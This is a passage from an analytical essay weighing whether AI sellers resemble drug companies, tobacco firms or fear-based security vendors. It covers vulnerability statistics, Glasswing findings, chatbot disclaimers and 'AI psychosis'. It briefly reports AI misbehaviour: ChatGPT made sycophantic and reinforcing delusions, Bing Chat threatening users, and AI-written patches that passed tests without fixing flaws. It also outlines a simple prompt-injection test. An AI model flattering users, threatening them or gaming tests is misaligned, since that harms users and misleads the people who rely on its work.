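| First half of 2026 | about 35,000, implied by the share | 495 | 1.4% |
| January to 13 November 2026 | 100,222 | 1,363 | 1.4% |

Recorded flaws rose by 108% from 2025 and exploited flaws by 54%, with nearly seven weeks of 2026 left. The additional 52,000 recorded flaws came with 479 additional exploited ones, a share of just under 1%, which is about half the share in 2025. So the flaws added by the wider search were probably less dangerous on average than those people were already finding, but hundreds of them were not harmless. This is only a rough gauge because attackers also use old flaws, and fewer than half of the exploited flaws VulnCheck listed in 2025 had been numbered that year.

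The table also suggests that exploitation sped up. If VulnCheck counted the same way throughout, it listed about 80 exploited flaws a month in the first half of 2026 and nearly 200 a month after that. In July, Garrity of VulnCheck called the impact of AI-assisted discovery "real but modest" and warned that exploitation can come months or years after a flaw becomes public. The later figures support that warning more than they support calling the impact "modest".

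Google's researchers also found an increase, using a narrower count. They found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. They attribute the increase mainly to attackers making faster use of flaws that already had a fix, possibly by having AI compare the old and new versions of a program. Publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw is in every machine whose owner has not yet installed it. Medicine has no close parallel, since diagnosing a harmless tumour does not make it spread.

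Some of the rise in recorded flaws has little to do with danger or with AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes the rise partly to changes in how organisations report flaws. Epoch AI (2026) gives an earlier example from 2024, when the Linux project gained the power to number its own flaws and began numbering thousands of routine bug fixes. The extra entries did not mean an equal rise in danger, just as panic disorder did not become a thousand times more common when doctors named it.

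Flaws found by AI do not look more trivial than other flaws. Garrity traced 1,061 of them and found that attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, almost the same share as for all flaws in that half-year. But 14 is a small number, and many of the flaws were so recent that attackers had had little time to use them.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Finding a real software flaw helps only if someone fixes it. Under Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos, Anthropic also searched open-source software itself and kept a public ledger of its findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in the ledger by 2 November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. In the previous two months, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck called this "a staggering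 failure".

Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives an unfairly low repair rate of 0.6%, because most of the findings are candidates that no person has checked, and software maintainers can't repair flaws nobody has reported to them. In October, Anthropic's staff had reviewed roughly 6,000 of about 29,000 findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, compares the 217 with 4,866 more flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, which gives a rate of about 4%, still a low figure.

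The ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed. For open-source software, though, the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to dealing with them.

Anthropic counted 94.2% of assessed findings as genuine. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of the 34 published reports they received through Anthropic's free scanning service. They confirmed only six of the 25 (24%), all low-severity, and concluded that the other 19 were not vulnerabilities.

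The two percentages probably describe different groups of reports, because the scanning service leaves more of the checking to maintainers. People have also searched curl for flaws for decades, and the fewer real ones remain, the larger the share of reports that will be wrong. Some of the 19 may have been ordinary bugs with no security consequences, which is the closest thing in software to overdiagnosis. A buyer would learn more from the curl figures than from the 94.2%, because the people who judged the curl reports had not written them.

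AI could also write the repairs, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested whether ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could repair six serious security flaws. Few of the attempts closed every known route of attack without breaking something else. Some added fragile code that passed the tests but did not fix the underlying cause. The researchers, who work for the password company 1Password, deliberately chose complex flaws. Both models' developers have since released stronger models.

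VulnCheck's criticism of Glasswing deserves the same scrutiny as Anthropic's claims. The company sells data on which flaws attackers are using, so it gains if customers believe that there are far too many flaws to fix and that most can wait. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers said, "We don't have a security problem anymore. We have a data problem now." Attackers have used only two of Anthropic's 442 published flaws, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that the danger was overstated. It could equally be a sign that defenders repaired the flaws in time.

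Cheap ways of sorting the flaws exist. In October, curl began asking people to report minor flaws in public, where more volunteers can help to assess and fix them, and to keep only the serious ones private. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told federal bodies to set their deadlines by asking four questions about each flaw:

- Can someone reach the affected system from the internet?
- Have attackers already used the flaw?
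- Can they fully automate the attack?
- Would it give them partial or full control?

The worst combination requires a repair within three days. This is the same approach as treating osteoporosis patients based on their actual fracture risk, and any company can copy it for free.

The second question is harder because answering it requires knowing which flaws attackers are using. CISA publishes a free list of exploited flaws, and VulnCheck offers a free basic version of its own list. VulnCheck counted 61 newly exploited flaws that attackers used against its decoy machines in the first half of 2026, 12 of which CISA had listed.

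## Where does the comparison with drug companies break down?

The comparison breaks down most clearly for companies that run chatbots. OpenAI does not gain when more people think ChatGPT reinforces delusions, whereas GlaxoSmithKline gained when more people thought they had restless legs syndrome. The comparison is also weaker where outsiders can check a failure themselves, a new model may remove the problem, or the buyer has engineers who can test the remedy. These differences protect some buyers much better than others. For some AI sellers, the tobacco or computer security industry is a better comparison than the drug industry.

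### Outsiders can reproduce some AI failures

A user can test whether an AI assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection by hiding an instruction on a web page, asking the assistant to summarise the page, and seeing whether it follows the instruction. The test takes minutes and doesn't require a vendor, and the programmer who named the problem had no remedy to sell. No similar test can settle whether dread of giving speeches amounts to social anxiety disorder, because two psychiatrists may agree on every fact about a patient and still disagree about how much distress counts as an illness.

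This advantage is smaller than it looks. A nurse can measure blood pressure on demand, but that did not stop a panel from creating "pre-hypertension". The panel moved the line, and the measurement stayed the same. AI sellers can do something similar by choosing how many attempts count as one attack. Suppose an attack works on 2% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

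1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

A developer could truthfully advertise that its model resists 98% of attempts, and a vendor could truthfully warn that a persistent attacker gets through 87% of the time. Neither figure measures how many people are attacking or what they could steal, and the net-harm test depends on both.

Some failures also depend on how a person reacts. A document is workslop, for example, only if a colleague finds it useless. Researchers can simulate conversations to test whether a chatbot keeps agreeing with a false belief, but they cannot ethically try to induce psychosis in a volunteer. So reproducibility helps most with security flaws and least with the failures that most resemble mild illness.

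### The next model may change the problem

A developer can change how its chatbot fails for millions of people overnight, whereas restless legs syndrome stayed the same whatever GlaxoSmithKline was selling. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT more likely to validate users' doubts and reinforce negative emotions. OpenAI quickly reversed the update over safety concerns. According to The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks*, reports of delusional thinking linked to ChatGPT rose sharply after the update. Press coverage may explain part of that rise, since people who had read about such cases would be more likely to report one.

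The philosophers Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, describe how OpenAI later made GPT-5 less agreeable, users complained that it was cold, and the company made it friendlier again within weeks. They suggest that a company will find it hard to give up flattery if it keeps people using the product.

This instability is a commercial risk for a third-party vendor, because its customers may leave if the next model no longer needs a filter. Similar things have happened in medicine, where a short course of antibiotics could replace years of drugs such as Zantac once doctors accepted that a bacterium caused most ulcers. But a drug company can usually expect its condition to last for decades, whereas an AI vendor has a reason to sell quickly, or to stretch the failure category to include whatever the new model still gets wrong. There seems to be no documented case of a vendor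 deliberately stretching a category this way. Some AI failures also last longer. Prompt injection was a problem in 2022 and still topped OWASP's list in 2026.

Researchers with nothing to sell have trouble with changing models too. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) audited mental health advice from 41 models. Only five had a dated version that would stay fixed. The others were available only under general names or version labels, and developers can update the software behind some of these without notice. Anyone who repeats the audit next year may therefore be testing different software under the same name.

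### Firms can test what they buy, but nobody prescribes it

Doctors are an imperfect check on drug companies, but in the Paxil experiment they refused many requests. Drug companies could weaken this check by paying doctors and funding their courses, but not remove it. Nobody with a comparable duty stands between a company selling prompt injection filters and its customers. A consultant may recommend a filter, but needs no licence and may earn a commission.

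Large firms also need less protection than patients do. A bank's security team can run a filter for a month, attack it, count the false alarms and cancel the contract. A patient learns much less from a month on an antidepressant, because she can't know how she would have felt without it. AI security also has many outside specialists who readily challenge vendors' claims, as they did with the ransomware paper that MIT Sloan withdrew.

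But technical staff have their own interests, since a security chief who reports a growing threat may get a bigger budget. And many buyers have no technical staff. A school that wants to catch AI-written essays may have nobody who can evaluate a detector, and a personnel department cannot benchmark a coaching programme.

An AI product's mistakes may harm someone other than the buyer. A patient who takes an unnecessary drug gets the side effects herself, but when a school buys a bad detector, its errors harm the students it wrongly flags. A school that isn't harmed by false alarms has less reason to look for them.

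### The missing disclaimers

A drug company sells more when people take a condition seriously, but a chatbot company will usually sell more when people don't worry about its product's errors, so we might expect its warnings to fade. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) looked for such a decline in medical advice. They submitted 500 medical questions and 1,500 images (mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin) three times each to models from several developers. They counted a statement as a disclaimer only if it was about the model's own limits, for example that it was not qualified to give medical advice.

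| Year of model | Replies to questions with a disclaimer | Replies to images with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | not tested |
| 2023 | 12.4% | 19.6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | no overall figure |
| 2025 | 0.97% | 1.05% |

Disclaimers probably became rarer, but the figures are less reliable than they look. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 1.05% for images does not fit the paper's own results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The unweighted average for the four 2025 models across the three types of image is about 10%, roughly half the 2023 rate.

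*Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, which tested chatbots on hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's replies. But Sharma and colleagues had found hardly any in the late-2024 versions of GPT-4o. How often chatbots include disclaimers may depend heavily on what people ask and how they ask it.

The narrow definition matters even more because Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) reports such advice in 97% of 908 replies from four models to real patients' questions. In the larger audit by Flathers and colleagues, 85% of 35,055 replies recommended seeing a professional and 11% contained a disclaimer. The 85% may be too high, because an AI model classified the replies. In a sample that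 people also checked, the AI model found such advice in 85% of replies and the people in 74%.

Chatbots seldom state that they are not doctors, but they usually advise people to see one. For someone with chest pain, that advice is more useful than the disclaimer.

Developers may plausibly have dropped the disclaimers to sell more, but outsiders cannot see their reasons. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, O'Donnell quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who thinks that removing disclaimers makes people worry less about false medical advice and says, "It's increasing the usage." Sharma and colleagues also found that models with more accurate diagnoses gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), so developers may have thought the warning was becoming less necessary.

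Disclaimer rates vary too much across models to suggest a common policy. In the 2026 audit, 21 of the 41 models included a disclaimer in under 2% of replies, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. When people described their own symptoms, the rate fell from 91% in Qwen 3.5 Plus to 51% in Qwen 3.7 Plus and 4% in Qwen 3.8 Max.

None of these explanations resembles disease mongering, in which a company would publicise the danger. Their closest parallel in drug marketing is an advertisement that leaves out the side effects.

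### Who gains from the label "AI psychosis"?

"AI psychosis" is a new name for a frightening condition, and it spread through the press with little hard evidence. That fits the five-part pattern, but the companies best placed to profit from a label mostly had reason to dislike this one. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard raised the concern in 2023, according to The Decoder, and journalists made the label famous in 2025. Ashleigh Golden of Stanford told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the term was "not in any clinical diagnostic manual" but that people had coined it in response to a worrying pattern. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association said there were "just a lot of anecdotal stories".

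Some people inside the industry gave warnings too. According to Invezz's *Delusions and the dark side* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, said reports of delusions and unhealthy attachment kept rising and that nobody should dismiss them as fringe cases.

Nielsen and Osler think the label is too broad. They quote a definition from other researchers that covers the onset or worsening of any adverse psychological symptoms after intense or prolonged use of AI. A person with an anxiety disorder who slept worse after weeks of chatbot use would meet this definition without having lost touch with reality. The label also groups people by what their delusions are about, but a belief that a chatbot is divine might come from schizophrenia or from bipolar disorder, which need different treatment. Delusions about machines are also not new. In 1810, a doctor described James Tilly Matthews,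 who believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him.

The argument that chatbots can't make healthy people psychotic is weaker. It rests on the claim that, if they could, such heavy use would have produced many more cases. But nobody has counted the cases systematically, and a modest increase in a rare illness would be hard to notice. It seems safer to say that the cause is unknown.

Nielsen and Osler also worry that the label may shame people out of seeking help. But they see one good reason to keep it, since an alarming name puts pressure on companies to make their products safer. Drug companies benefit commercially from raising awareness of a condition, whereas here awareness works against the companies' commercial interest. Campaigners for regulation can still stretch a definition as easily as a drug company can, even if they sell nothing.

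Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT can reinforce delusional thinking and that the company misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failed to disclose known risks (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. All the allegations may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

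The states have yet to prove their case. If they do, the best medical comparison will be the paroxetine trial in adolescents, whose first publications left out a serious risk. The marketing of the same drug for social anxiety disorder is a worse match, because the company wanted people to notice a problem.

### The tobacco industry's manufacture of doubt

Tobacco companies had a harmful product and wanted people to think the harm was unproven. According to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), in 1954 they ran "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in over 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with the people who protect public health. They also set up a research council, which rejected proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking and sought out work that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds.

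Abdalla and Abdalla argue that research funding from technology companies can serve the same four purposes as tobacco money: making the company look responsible, influencing universities, steering which questions scientists study, and finding academics who will take the company's side. To see how widespread this funding is, they checked the CVs of computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto.

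| Faculty | Direct funding from large technology companies, where funding is known | The same, counting unknown as unfunded |
|---|---|---|
| All computer scientists | 77 of 149 (52%) | 77 of 267 (29%) |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 19 of 49 (39%) |

Counting past jobs and graduate funding raised the share of AI ethics researchers with an industry tie to 32 of 33, but an internship years earlier was enough to count. Like the industry ties of medical panels, these ties don't show that anyone's conclusions changed.

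Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the technology companies intend to manipulate anyone. The tobacco companies' motives became clear only when lawsuits forced them to release their documents, and nothing comparable had happened to the technology companies by 2021. Abdalla and Abdalla also admit that they chose tobacco partly because it provokes a negative gut reaction. That reaction is effective at getting readers' attention, but it is also a reason to be careful with the comparison.

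The tobacco industry also asked for more research whenever regulation came up. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, call this the "Deny and Delay Playbook" and warn that demands for evidence can serve the same purpose in AI. As an example of corporate silence, they cite Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what went wrong. When developers withhold such information, it is harder for others to meet demands for evidence.

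This is awkward for critics of disease mongering, who also ask for better evidence before anyone accepts an alarming claim. Casper and colleagues don't reject evidence, but they object to a standard so high that governments cannot even require companies to disclose what they know. In both situations, it is sensible to ask for data from whoever already has it. A vendor can publish its filter's false alarms, and a developer what it knows about conversations in which its chatbot encouraged a delusion.

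### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think AI executives have reversed the tobacco industry's strategy of playing down the harm its products do. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) points out that even the nuclear industry always minimised the risk of catastrophe, whereas AI executives warn that their technology could wipe out civilisation. In Kayser-Bril's view, these warnings make present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and suggest that only the companies can control what they have made.

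The evidence is mostly a sequence of events. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models, but none of them paused. That September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the companies' warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised their voluntary rules. A few months after that, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to water down the Act. An engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute had already called the warnings "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

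The timing is suggestive, but politicians had other reasons to weaken the Act, including fear of falling behind the United States. The industry also hasn't kept to one message. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has dismissed fears of an AI takeover. Casper and colleagues quote opponents of a California safety bill who attacked it for addressing disasters no one had yet observed, and a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz who made a similar argument about AI policy in general. If talk of extinction reliably protected companies from regulation, their investors would have little reason to argue against it.

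For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich digitalisation initiative. People who had seen dramatic warnings about AI remained highly concerned about current problems. This is good evidence against the claim that such warnings distract ordinary readers, but it doesn't settle whether they distract legislators, who have limited time and also hear from lobbyists.

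The usual reply to critics such as Kayser-Bril is that AI executives did not invent the risk. *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* was written by someone who had been close to the subject since at least 2009, before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed. People outside the companies still raise the risk, including OpenAI's opponents. Fortune reports that Idaho's October 2026 lawsuit accuses the company of creating "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" as well as causing deaths and cyberattacks. Xinhua adds that some of the legal demands would restrict self-improving AI unless developers can show that it is aligned with human values. In these lawsuits, at least, the distant danger has not drawn attention away from present harms.

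This reply refutes the claim that executives invented the risk, but they could still have exploited it. GlaxoSmithKline did not invent restless legs syndrome either. Lobbying records would be better evidence of whether executives exploited the risk, because they could show whether the companies that warned of extinction were also lobbying against rules on discrimination or deepfakes.

### Fear-based selling in computer security

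Security companies were using fear to sell products long before chatbots existed. In 1992, John McAfee, who sold antivirus software, warned that the Michelangelo virus might strike as many as five million computers on 6 March. Later estimates put the number damaged at 10,000 to 20,000. McAfee's defenders could argue that the publicity had led people to clean their machines in time. OWASP explains the low number of prompt injection incidents in a similar way.

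A later American case is closer to disease mongering. In 2019, Office Depot and its supplier Support.com agreed to pay $35 million to settle a Federal Trade Commission complaint about a free "PC Health Check". According to the agency, store staff asked customers four questions, such as whether the computer had become slow. If a customer said yes to any of them, the program reported signs of malware, regardless of what was on the machine. The companies then sold repairs. In the survey behind the 43% figure for female sexual dysfunction, one yes was also enough to count a woman as having the condition, although the researchers were not selling a treatment.

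Most security sellers don't need to widen a definition, because everyone already agrees that theft is bad. They can exaggerate how likely it is instead. Their customers have trouble judging the product afterwards, since a year without a break-in might mean that the software worked or that nobody attacked. But the attackers are real and they adapt, so a threat that is rare this year may be common next year, an argument few drug companies could make about irritable bowel syndrome.

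### Which model fits which seller

The best comparison depends on whom the failure harms and who can sell them something. If an AI model helps criminals break into a bank, a developer can profit from the bank's fear by selling it protection. But when a chatbot encourages its own users' delusions, the developer may lose customers by warning about it. One company can be in both positions. In September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its most alarming rating for hacking, and in October it was defending ChatGPT's safety against the states.

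| Model | Closest AI sellers | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Disease mongering | Coaching firms and consultancies, such as BetterUp with workslop | Customers may be able to try the free steps first |
| Fear-based security selling | Third-party vendors, such as Safe Security; developers when they sell security tools | AISI broadly confirmed the developers' warnings |
| Tobacco-style doubt | Developers defending consumer chatbots, such as OpenAI | No proof so far that they set out to mislead, and their chatbots still refer most patients to professionals |
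| Extinction as a distraction | Developers that warn of catastrophe while lobbying against rules on present harms | Outsiders raised the danger first, and the public does not seem distracted |
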